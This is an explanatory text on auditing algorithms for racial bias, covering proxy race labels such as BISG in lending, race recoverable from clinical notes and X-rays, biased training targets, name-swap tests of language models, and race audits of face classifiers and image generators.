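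The working paper tested both labels on PPP loans whose owners had reported their race. The photograph-based label had a correlation of 0.87 with self-identified race, where 1 would be a perfect match. For BISG, the paper gives two correlations, 0.52 in the introduction and 0.37 in the results. The 0.37 is for a yes-or-no label and fits the paper's error rates. The 0.52 is probably for the underlying probability, which holds more information.

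By the yes-or-no label, BISG found 49% of the owners who identified as Black, and only 36% of the owners it labelled Black identified that way. Some of this error arises because the researchers drew the label at random, so an owner with a 0.20 probability of being Black had a 20% chance of the Black label. In the invented example above, random draws would find 61% of the Black people, while giving each person the most likely label would find 80%. The 49% is therefore not a measure of BISG's recall in general.

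The errors followed the pattern in that example. Among owners classified as Black by either BISG or photograph, those in postcodes with an above-median share of Black residents were 27 percentage points less likely to have been missed by BISG, and those with a postgraduate degree were 5 points more likely. Non-Black owners whom BISG wrongly labelled Black were more common in poorer areas. So the group that BISG labels Black is poorer and less educated than the group that identifies as Black.

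### The gap in loan approvals

The researchers then studied Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards each small business's loan application to several lenders. They had 47,504 decisions from 2017 to 2019. Lendio has no self-reported race data, so here they used the photograph-based label as the reference.

| Label | Black approval rate | Non-Black approval rate | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
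| Photograph | 6.2% | 8.5% | 2.3 points | 0.73 |
| BISG | 7.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 points | 0.84 |

BISG understated the gap by 43%. The impact ratios, calculated here from the approval rates, fall on either side of 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. That rule applies to employment, but an auditor who used it for lending would flag the same decisions under one label but not the other.

Dividing the applications by both labels shows how this happens. Lenders approved 5.6% of applications from owners who were Black by both labels, and 6.7% of those from Black owners whom BISG did not label Black. They approved 8.7% of those from owners whom BISG wrongly labelled Black, about the same as the 8.5% for everyone else. Including these wrongly labelled owners raises the average approval rate of BISG's "Black" group.

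Adjusting for the lender, the year and the amount requested narrowed the gap between labels somewhat. After adjustment, applicants labeled Black from photographs were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be approved, and those labeled Black by BISG were 1.1 points less likely. Neither figure establishes discrimination, because the data don't include the applicants' credit risk.

The sample is also unusual. Only 11,190 of Lendio's 160,942 firms had an owner with a usable photograph, and people with detailed LinkedIn profiles are probably better educated than most owners. The study is good evidence that BISG can substantially understate a gap, but the 43% figure may not apply to other lenders.

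Greenwald and colleagues argue that photographs may suit studies of discrimination better than self-reports, because photographs capture how other people see someone. This reasoning would apply when a bank manager meets the applicant. But nearly half the Lendio applications went to fintechs, many of which presumably never saw the owner's face. In those cases, the photograph is mainly a more accurate substitute for self-identified race.

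Researchers still rely on BISG where they have no such substitute. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used it in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* to audit 79,251 personal loans from a fintech platform. The lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that its prices favoured Black borrowers. They got similar results when they assigned each borrower their most likely race. But both versions use the same BISG probabilities, so comparing them can't show whether the result would hold for people who identify as Black.

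### Lenders that adapt to the regulator's label

BISG's errors could also change lenders' behaviour. If a regulator judges lenders by BISG, a lender can improve its record by approving more people whom BISG labels Black, whether or not they are Black. Greenwald and colleagues model this effect mathematically.

The model has two groups, A and B, and a lender that values loans to group B less, for whatever reason. Each applicant also has an individual cost to the lender, and the lender approves everyone whose cost is below a cut-off. The regulator limits the gap in approval rates, but it can see only q, each applicant's BISG probability of belonging to B. The lender's best cut-off for an applicant from group j is then

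cut-off = μⱼ + λ × (q ÷ s_B − (1 − q) ÷ s_A)

Here μⱼ is the value the lender places on loans to group j, λ measures how hard the rule is to satisfy, and s_A and s_B are the groups' shares of applicants. The term in brackets rises with q and is the same for both groups. The lender therefore becomes more generous to everyone with a high q and stricter with everyone with a low q. The cut-offs for two applicants with the same q, one from each group, still differ by μ_A − μ_B, as they did without the rule.

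In the model fitted to the Lendio data, an unregulated lender would approve 9.02% of non-Black applicants and 4.58% of Black applicants, a gap of 4.44 percentage points. If the regulator required equal rates under BISG, it would see 8.07% for both groups and conclude that the gap had gone. The true rates would be 8.24% for non-Black applicants and 7.15% for Black applicants. The rule would close about three-quarters of the gap because Black applicants have a higher q on average, but it would help Black applicants with a low q least.

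Greenwald and colleagues consider the approval data consistent with lenders adapting in this way, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that BISG mismeasures the gap. In their own model, BISG understates the gap by about a fifth even with no regulation, so an understatement alone doesn't establish that lenders are adapting. If lenders were favouring applicants with a high q, they should also approve a larger share of the Black owners whom BISG labels Black than of those it misses. In the Lendio data, the approval rate was 5.6% for those labelled Black and 6.7% for those missed, and it remained lower for the first group after adjustment for local income, education and similar factors. Lenders could still be adapting if something else about these applicants outweighed the effect, but the data don't show this.

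The study also found that, in the PPP data, BISG understated the share of loans going to Black owners much more often for fintechs than for small banks. Banks may have stronger reasons to look good under BISG, since regulators supervise them more closely. Fintechs may also attract more of the well-educated Black owners whom BISG tends to miss.

### Why a better label could favour richer areas

In the last part of the study, Greenwald and colleagues ask who would gain if regulators replaced BISG with applicants' actual race, using the photograph-based label as a stand-in for actual race. They treat this as two changes. Lenders would stop getting credit for approving people with a high BISG probability of being Black, and would start getting credit for approving people who are Black.

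The first change moves loans away from poor and heavily Black neighbourhoods, because an address there raises the BISG probability of being Black for everyone, including White residents. The second moves some loans back, since many Black owners live there. But others live in richer, whiter areas, where lenders received little credit under BISG for approving them. On balance, Black owners would get a larger share of loans, and richer areas with more graduates and slightly fewer Black residents would also gain.

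The researchers could estimate the direction of these shifts but not their size, and they assumed that the two changes would be equally strong. They calculated that the shift towards richer areas would reverse if the new incentive were about 1.45 times as strong as the old one. That seems unlikely under their model, because a less accurate label requires a stronger incentive to close the same gap. A regulator who wanted to help poor neighbourhoods as well as Black owners could measure income separately instead of relying on a racial label that correlates with it.

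### LinkedIn's privacy-preserving method

An organisation with self-reported race for some people can combine it with estimates for everyone else. LinkedIn has self-reports for only about 6% of its US members, and those who answer its survey may differ from those who don't. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system LinkedIn built to test its algorithms for racial disparities without storing a racial label for each member or letting its staff look one up.

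The system starts with BISG probabilities for six racial categories. For members who answered the survey it uses their answers, but first it deliberately falsifies some of them. This technique, called randomised response, keeps a true answer with probability

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other categories at random. Here k is the number of categories, and ε sets the balance between accuracy and privacy. With k = 6 and ε = 4.5, the system keeps about 94.7% of answers and changes about 5.3%. Anyone who saw a member's entry could not be certain that it was what she had reported.

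A survey answer would still stand out because it gives one race a probability of 1, while BISG estimates are nearly always lower. The system therefore reduces any probability above 0.825 to just below that level and spreads the remainder over the other races.

Next, the system has to match these probabilities with the results of the algorithm under test. The testing team holds the probabilities and the product team holds the results, and neither should learn what the other knows about any member. Each team encrypts its list of member numbers with a secret key and passes it to the other team, which encrypts it again with its own key. The order of encryption doesn't matter, so each member has the same doubly encrypted number on both lists. The testing team can then match the rows without knowing whose they are.

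The product team also encrypts its results, in a form that lets the testing team multiply them by the race probabilities and add them up without decrypting them. The product team then decrypts only the totals for each race. Afterwards the system deletes the individual records. Members can opt out of the whole process.

In a demonstration that left the results unencrypted to make the numbers easier to compare, the system estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior jobs. An earlier LinkedIn analysis that used only survey answers put the shares at 34.6% and 33.4%. The gaps are similar, but the levels differ so much that the two analyses can't have covered similar groups of members. The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether the 1.4-point gap is right.

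The privacy steps probably make gaps between groups look smaller. Even if the system keeps a Black member's answer, she counts as at most 82.5% Black, and the rest of her result goes into other groups' averages. Badrinarayanan and colleagues list correcting for the falsified answers as future work. Encryption protects the estimates without making them more accurate, and the system still depends on BISG for about 94% of members. Adding first names to BISG made no meaningful difference to its accuracy on LinkedIn's members.

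Meta's system for housing ads also combines BISG with encryption and added noise, but it involves outside organisations in the calculation. In Project Lighthouse, Airbnb has an outside partner estimate what race people would perceive a guest to be, and compares how often hosts accept guests from each group. Perceived race is a sensible label for that test because a host who turns a guest away may have seen only a name and a photograph.

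## Inputs that carry race without a race field

BISG is designed to estimate race from a surname and an address. A hiring model that receives the same two fields could make much the same estimate as a side effect of learning to predict something else. Both fields are proxies, variables other than race that carry information about it. Deleting the race column leaves the proxies in place, so an auditor needs to find out how much the remaining columns reveal about race.

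### Predicting race from the inputs

The standard test is to train a second model to predict race. Suppose 1,000 past applicants for the accounts job reported their race. The auditor trains the second model on 700 of them, using exactly the inputs that the hiring model receives, such as schooling, job history and length of commute. She then tests it on the other 300, because a model can memorise the people in its training data. If someone applied twice, both applications have to go in the same set.

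The usual score is the area under the curve, or AUC. If the auditor picks one Black and one White applicant at random from the 300, the AUC is the chance that the model rates the Black applicant as more likely to be Black. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In a mostly White file, a model that labels everyone White would have high accuracy but an AUC of only 0.5.

If the score is well above 0.5, the auditor looks for the source by removing or altering a suspect feature, retraining the second model and measuring again. If the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.65 without the commute, the commute carried information about race that the other inputs lacked. If it stays at 0.80, the commute may still carry race, because another input, such as the location of the applicant's school, can supply the same information. Removing related features together, as well as one at a time, helps detect this.

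### Nurses' notes

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran this test on nurses' notes from a large hospital in Boston and another in New York. The labels were self-reported race from the patients' health records, and the researchers kept only the 57,839 patients recorded as Black or White. They first deleted words that state race, such as "African-American", "Creole" and "Caucasian", which they found by training a simple model on the notes and reading through its most predictive words. In the New York notes they also deleted neighbourhoods, area codes and hospitals that could stand in for race.

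The best model still predicted race from the redacted notes with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing common words about skin lowered the Boston figure to 0.76. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered it only to 0.73.

Some words about illness, such as "sickle" and "asthma", predicted that a patient was Black. Others were about religion or origin. "Baptist" predicted Black patients, and "kosher" and "Russian" predicted White ones. A third group depended on what the nurse noticed or thought. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted White patients, although nurses should record these signs in everyone, and the researchers worry that nurses miss them on darker skin. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients.

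Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The researchers conclude that human experts can't detect the signs of race that the models detect. The physicians clearly found the task hard, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the model did no better than chance on these ten notes either. It had classified four correctly and four incorrectly, and gave uncertain predictions for the other two.

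### X-rays and other scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that models could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, even though an X-ray doesn't show skin colour and radiologists generally believe that they can't tell race from one. The models' AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Models trained on one hospital's chest X-rays also worked well on another's.

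The researchers then looked for an explanation by predicting race from other facts about the patients alone. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build combined gave 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the chest X-rays.

Altering the images didn't show where the racial information comes from either. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 after the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the image, such as bone. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and most squares gave at least 0.75 on their own. An auditor therefore can't remove the racial information by deleting one part of an X-ray, the way they could delete a postcode field.

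Researchers still disagree about what the models detect. *Not Color Blind* (2021) reports that a model could predict race even from premature babies' retinal images reduced to black-and-white maps of the blood vessels. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that heart ultrasounds gave much weaker predictions of race than of age or sex. The race predictions also transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, likewise attributes race prediction largely to non-biological cues. Differences in equipment can't be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues got similar results from models trained on images from a single type of equipment and a single hospital.

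### Whether the model uses race

A high AUC shows that race can be recovered from the inputs, but not that the audited system uses it. Banerjee and colleagues tried to get closer to that question by testing a model trained to detect disease. They replaced its last layer, which turns the model's internal features into a diagnosis, with a new one trained to predict race, and froze the rest. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that such models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

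Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why this doesn't follow. They repeated the test, again with self-reported race, on two networks that had never been trained on medical images. One had been trained to classify everyday photographs, and the other had random weights.

| Network with a new last layer for race | AUC on Stanford's chest X-rays |
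|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease | 0.78–0.80 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Random settings | 0.67–0.75 |

The network trained on photographs did about as well as the disease model, even though it could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. A high score therefore doesn't settle whether a model uses race, although a low score would be good evidence that it doesn't.

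Glocker and colleagues propose three further tests. The first is to resample the test patients so that the racial groups have similar ages and rates of disease. Before resampling, the Stanford model wrongly classified as clear 23% of the X-rays of Black patients with a recorded finding, compared with 20% for White patients. Afterwards, the rate was 20% for both groups, which suggests that the gap came from differences between the patients. The second is to train one model to predict disease, race and sex together. Its disease predictions were no better than before, so the racial information apparently didn't help. The third is to map the model's internal features and check whether the ones that separate sick from healthy patients also separate racial groups, which they mostly did not.

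The researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they couldn't rule out weak use. One disparity remained after the resampling. The Stanford model detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of affected Black patients' X-rays, compared with 78% of affected White patients' X-rays.

Making race harder to recover does not necessarily reduce a disparity. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained disease models on altered X-rays from the Boston hospital, then tested them on X-rays from Stanford. They measured race prediction by replacing the models' last layer, as Banerjee and colleagues had.

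| Alteration | Race AUC | Diagnosis AUC | Average gap in diagnosis AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Everything but the lung area masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Image cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |

Cropping did well on all three measures for the Stanford images, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it. On the Boston images, however, it made race no harder to predict and slightly widened the gap between groups. Masking hid race best on the Stanford images, but it made diagnosis worse and did not change the gap.

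A disparity can also arise from the cut-off. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at the same two hospitals. None was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one racial group than in another. But each model applied a single cut-off to everyone, and at that cut-off false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. The same pattern appeared in models built on a network with random settings, so the gap can arise even when the underlying network has learned nothing about race.

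### Which label the test should predict

Each of these studies tested its inputs against one racial label per patient, and a different label could give a different result. A nurse who writes "pale" is describing what she saw, so her notes may predict observer-assigned race better than self-identified race. A surname carries information about ancestry, and an address reflects residential segregation. For a patient whose appearance is ambiguous, either could predict self-identified race better than a physical description would.

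Gichoya and colleagues define racial identity as a combination of how people see themselves and how others see them, and use self-reports as a proxy for both. The proxy probably works for most patients in their data. They left out Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded them inconsistently, which removed a group whose self-identified and ascribed labels often disagree.

Hospital race labels described as "self-reported" may not always come from the patient. Lotfinia and colleagues call the labels from the Boston hospital "recorded" race and use each patient's most frequent entry across admissions. They would need that rule only if some patients' entries differed between admissions, and either the patient or whoever filled in the form could have made the change.

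An auditor who has both kinds of label should run the test against each. The difference between the two AUCs can mislead, though, because one label may be noisier. If a clerk picked a race at random for every tenth applicant, the AUC against the clerk's labels would fall even if the inputs reflected appearance perfectly.

The people whose labels differ are more informative. The auditor can train the second model only on people whose two labels agree, so that neither label has an advantage, and then apply it to the rest. Suppose 40 applicants identify as Hispanic but the clerk recorded them as White. If a model trained on interviewers' notes classifies 30 of them as White, the notes follow appearance more than self-identification. If a model trained on surnames and addresses classifies 32 of them as Hispanic, those inputs follow self-identification. With only 40 people, each percentage has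 a margin of error of about 13 points, so a result near half and half would not show which label the inputs follow.

This check matters most when the available labels are poor. Courts recorded most Hispanic defendants as White in the data Finlay and colleagues studied. An auditor who had only those labels could conclude that a defendant's file reveals little about Hispanic identity, even if the surname indicates it.

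### Deciding what counts as a proxy

The test measures how well the inputs predict race, but it can't establish the level at which an input becomes unacceptable. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds no settled definition of a racial proxy in law or statistics. Courts have treated location and ancestry as proxies, but have declined to do so for some hairstyles closely associated with race. Programmers who delete "proxies" therefore have to rely on their own intuitions about race. Those intuitions can miss the strongest proxies, since online purchases or location data may correlate more closely with race than income or postcode does.

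The article separates two legal concerns. The first is that a variable stands in for race, so that using it is disguised disparate treatment, as when a recruiter rejects applicants from a postcode because Black people live there. The second is that a variable correlated with race produces unequal results, as when a model marks down long commutes. The question is then how much inequality is acceptable.

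Some statistical methods try to avoid the definition by removing the racial component from every input. The article objects that this assumes race exists separately from its proxies, when officials have long used such variables to decide what race someone was. In Bhagat Singh Thind's case, for example, the question put to the Supreme Court included his caste, ancestry and birthplace. The objection is a good reason not to call the resulting model "colourblind", but a weaker reason not to use the method to reduce a measured disparity, since that doesn't require race to exist separately.

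An auditor has to weigh what an input reveals about race against what it contributes to the decision. Deleting "sickle" from nurses' notes would make race harder to predict, but it would also hide a serious disease from a model meant to help treat it.

### When the training target carries race

The outcome a model learns to predict can also carry race, so checking the inputs is not enough. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The developers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

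The assumption fails when patients have unequal access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so cost more. Suppose each chronic illness adds $1,000 a year to a White patient's costs but only $700 to a Black patient's, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $3,500. A White patient then qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs five.

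Obermeyer and colleagues found the same kind of gap in real data. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A check of the algorithm's accuracy would have missed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to report who chose the target and what alternatives those people considered. That would help, but an auditor can also test the target directly by comparing people who score the same on a better measure of what the target is supposed to represent. That measure was illness for the health algorithm, and for a hiring model trained on managers'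 ratings it might be the number of accounts each recruit completed correctly.

The test doesn't necessarily need a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets for the health-cost case. It reports that its method could identify the least biased target using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

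A biased target does more harm when the inputs reveal race, as Adam and colleagues showed in a simulation with their redacted notes. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and randomly assigned half of them an invented condition that called for treatment. They then simulated treatment decisions that favoured White patients and trained a model to predict those decisions from the notes and the condition. When the decisions treated eligible White patients 10 percentage points more often, the model recommended treatment for White patients about 3 points more often, and when the bias was 30 points, the model's gap was nearly 10.

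The model had no race field, and there was no medical reason to treat the groups differently because the condition was equally common in both. It still reproduced about a third of the bias by detecting race from the nurses' wording. Because the researchers invented the treatment decisions, the simulation shows that a model can reproduce bias from redacted notes, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

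### Swapping names

The most direct way to find out whether a system uses a proxy is to change only the proxy and see whether the output changes. This is hard with an X-ray but easy with a name. In a name-swap test, the auditor gives a language model the same CV under names associated with different races.

The CV doesn't belong to a real person, so there is no self-identified race to compare with the result. The test measures how the model responds to perceived race, meaning the race that a name suggests. This makes it suitable for studying discrimination by a reader who sees only a name.

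Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, applied the method to hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote 48 short profiles with no pronouns, ages, locations or other demographic clues. To these they attached names from a pool of 30 that covered three racial groups and two genders, including Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez. For each hiring profile, the model decided whether to advance the candidate and gave a score from 0 to 100. Four models made 7,909 decisions, including repeated requests to measure how much the answers varied by chance.

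In an early draft of the study, the researchers reported that scores varied between groups about 2.4 times as much as they varied by chance, and interpreted this as a substantial disparity. The comparison was faulty because they measured the variation between groups from the highest to the lowest of six groups, but measured chance variation between only two runs. Even with no racial effect, the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores. Auditors who compare several groups could easily make the same mistake.

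The corrected results show little disparity. Names made a consistent difference in four of the 34 reported combinations of model, task and prompt, all in hiring. In those four, the average scores of the highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points, and names coded as white and male scored lowest each time. Three of the four models came from one company, and the study could have missed effects of moderate size. The short profiles may also have affected the results. Morla and colleagues cite research by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias worked in bare hiring prompts but failed once the prompts included realistic detail.

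The researchers also checked what the names convey. They showed each name on its own to four language models from three vendors and to ten volunteers. Every model and every volunteer identified the intended race of all 30 names. But the names also carried other signals:

| Volunteers' ratings | White-coded names | Black-coded names | Hispanic-coded names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended race identified | 100% | 100% | 100% |
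| Judged foreign-born | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Average familiarity, from 1 (rare) to 5 (common) | 3.95 | 3.01 | 3.95 |

The volunteers also judged Black-coded names to be of lower social status in 56% of ratings, but never judged White-coded names that way. One language model rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, and another rated none of them that way. If a system scores Lakisha Washington below Emily Walsh, it may therefore be responding to race, class, familiarity or some mixture of them. Morla and colleagues decline to interpret any result for the Hispanic-coded names as an effect of race, because the names suggest immigration so strongly. The ten volunteers, recruited by the researchers, are a small and unrepresentative panel, but the differences in perceived birthplace are too large to be explained by that.

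The perfect recognition rate also limits how far the results apply to real applicants. The researchers chose names that signal race clearly, but many Black Americans share surnames with White Americans. A model that treats Lakisha Washington fairly could still disadvantage a Black applicant called Anne Smith because of her address or the wording of an interviewer's notes, and a name-swap test would not detect it.

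## Outputs that assign or suggest race

Race can also appear in what a system produces. A face attribute classifier labels the person in a photograph by age, sex and race. An image generator asked for a lawyer returns no label, but viewers may all see the lawyer as a white man. An auditor can ask the person in a photograph what her race is but can't ask a generated person, so the two outputs need different checks.

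### Scoring a system that states a race

For each photograph, the auditor needs the system's label, the annotators' label and the self-identified race of the person shown, so that she can calculate precision and recall for each pair. Published scores often compare only the system and the annotators. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports an accuracy of 95.8% for a small classifier built on DeepSeek-VL2, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and responds in text). The test photographs came with annotations for four ethnicities. A score like this shows that the system has learned to label photographs as the annotators do, but the people in the photographs might still disagree with its labels.

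Annotators can agree with one another about a person's race and still not match how that person identifies. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, when one observer judged someone to be Native American, a second observer agreed 75% of the time. But that figure leaves out every Native American whom both observers judged to be White, because those cases count as agreement about White people.

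*Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* uses US Department of Veterans Affairs records to compare the race that observers had recorded for nearly a million people with the race those people reported. A classifier that copied the observers perfectly would score 100% against the observers' labels and, by the published counts, about 95% against people's own answers. But observers had recorded 58% of self-identified American Indians and Alaska Natives as White and, given the other entries, could have recorded at most 32% correctly, so the classifier's recall for that group would also be at most 32%. Because the group had only about 3,500 members, these errors barely lower the overall score.

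Agreement between observed and self-identified race can be lower or higher for other groups. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites a US health survey in which observers' labels matched self-identification for 98% of people who identified as White and 96% of those who identified as Black, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

An auditor with several photographs of each person should also count errors by person. Khan and Fu did a version of this with their four classifiers, recording what share of the predictions about each person went to the most common label. Someone with 25 photographs received 100 predictions. In every racial category, there were many people on whom the classifiers almost always agreed and many on whom they persistently disagreed. Random mistakes would have given nearly everyone a few inconsistent labels. A classifier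 with 90% accuracy may therefore be wrong about the same people nearly every time.

### Missing categories and free descriptions

Researchers often raise a classifier's measured accuracy by leaving out the groups it often misclassifies. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 computer-generated faces and reports 95–96% accuracy on race for two of them and 88% for the third. The researchers decided which race each face was meant to show and used only four categories, dropping Latino and Middle Eastern because classifiers confuse them with others. CLIP, one of the three classifiers, always picked one of the four categories, so it would have to assign one of them to a Latino face too.

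Human judges have similar trouble. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), 19 people each labelled 300 faces from six categories. Their labels were reliable for Asian, Black and White faces, but not for Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern ones, which the researchers merged into "Others". An auditor should report how many faces a system declined or was unable to label, alongside its accuracy on the rest. The three models in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* had the option to answer that race was unclear, so at least the undecided cases can be counted.

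A transition table shows which wrong labels a model assigns to each group. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model LaViDa-Dream classified 63% of faces labelled Latino or Hispanic, and 84% of those labelled Southeast Asian, as East Asian. LLaVA-1.5-7B did the same with 73% of the faces labelled Southeast Asian. These are small open models and stronger ones may do better, but anyone who used these two to count East Asian people in a photo collection would badly overcount.

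Vision-language models can also describe people in free text, which an auditor has to convert into categories before scoring. "A woman with dark skin" doesn't name a race, so a rule that converts it to "Black" adds the auditor's own ascription. The auditor should also count how often descriptions mention race for each self-identified group, since a model that mentions it only for Black people treats White as the default.

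Descriptions can differ by race without naming it. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) asked the model BLIP-2 questions about photographs of people who had reported their own ancestry, without mentioning ancestry in the questions. Neutral questions about a person's occupation sometimes produced answers such as "drug dealer" or "thief". Questions about what crime someone had committed, which a photograph can't answer, drew toxic replies more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin.

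### Auditing generated people

Every racial audit of an image generator uses ascribed race or a physical measure such as skin tone. The auditor chooses prompts, generates many images for each, has annotators or a classifier label them, and compares the results with a baseline, and each of these choices can change the finding.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) audited Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. All three are fast, cheap versions, and their makers' better models may behave differently. The prompts named no race and asked for a person with one of 50 occupations, from one of 50 places or with one of 50 surnames, such as "A person from Baltimore". The researchers picked occupations, places and names in which each racial group was well represented, so averages over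 the prompts don't describe typical use. Each prompt also asked for a plain portrait in the style of an identity photograph, which makes faces easier to classify but is not how most people use a generator.

Each model produced 100 images per prompt, or 15,000 in all. With 100 images, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the result for any single prompt is rough.

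Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted every image into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. To check its labels, two of the researchers labelled 300 images. Kappa was 0.79 between the two researchers and averaged 0.72 between them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, kappa was only 0.46, and Gemini was more likely to choose "Hispanic" for faces the researchers considered White. An earlier audit, *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), avoided this problem by merging seven categories into Black, white and neither. Annotators find those labels easier to apply, but an audit that uses them can't detect that a generator never produces anyone who looks Latino.

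Mucher and colleagues compared the labels with US census data, using the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × Σ |share of images labelled r − census share of r|

The sum runs over every racial category r. If a town is 50% White, 30% Black and 20% Asian and the images are 70% White, 10% Black and 20% Asian, the TVD is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. This means a fifth of the images would need a different label to match the census.

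| Average TVD | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Chance explains little of this. A generator that drew 100 faces at random from a population with roughly the national racial make-up would have an average TVD of about 0.06.

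TVD doesn't show which groups are underrepresented. All three models generally produced too few people whom Gemini labelled Black. Imagen had the largest shortfall, with only 172 such images, and fell below the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Imagen and Flux produced too many White people, while Stable Diffusion produced too few and showed too many chief executives and actors as Asian. Surnames closely tied to one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, came out close to the census in every model, but Charles, which has a higher share of Black holders, did not.

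### Two kinds of label in one comparison

The census shares in that comparison are mostly based on self-reported race, while the image shares are based on ascribed race. Suppose a city's residents identify as 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 13% Black and 7% Asian, and a classifier, given their photographs, labels two-fifths of the Hispanic residents White and everyone else as they identify. Even a generator that reproduced the residents' faces exactly would appear to produce 68% White and 12% Hispanic people, and an auditor would report a TVD of 0.08 and a shortage of Hispanic people.

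The remedy is to put both sides on the same footing by estimating how the classifier would label the real population:

expected share labelled r = Σ (share who identify as s) × (share of group s whom the classifier labels r)

The sum runs over every self-identified group s. The second factor comes from a transition table, which the auditor can build by running the classifier on photographs of people who have reported their race. The photographs should resemble the generated portraits in style, and the people in them should resemble the baseline population.

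Without that correction, Mucher and colleagues' findings about Hispanic people are the least reliable. Imagen seemed to produce too many Hispanic people for prompts about places, but Gemini's tendency to apply that label may account for some of them. This tendency also lowers the White count, so Imagen's surplus of White people would probably be larger by the researchers' own labels. The shortage of Black people is much harder to attribute to mixed labels. Observers in the veterans' records labelled 94% of self-identified Black people as Black, and an error of that size couldn't reduce a substantial population to 172 images out of 15,000.

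The result also depends on which population the outputs are compared with. Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the US census, but Mucher and colleagues point out that it would be closer to the world's population, which has a much larger Asian share. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object more broadly that machine learning relies on rigid American racial categories that don't suit Europe and erase people of mixed race. This is a good reason to limit the claim to American users, for whom the categories have legal and social meaning. Choosing the right population still doesn't settle what a generator should produce. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and a school might reasonably want pictures of lawyers that match or exceed that figure.

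### Measuring skin tone

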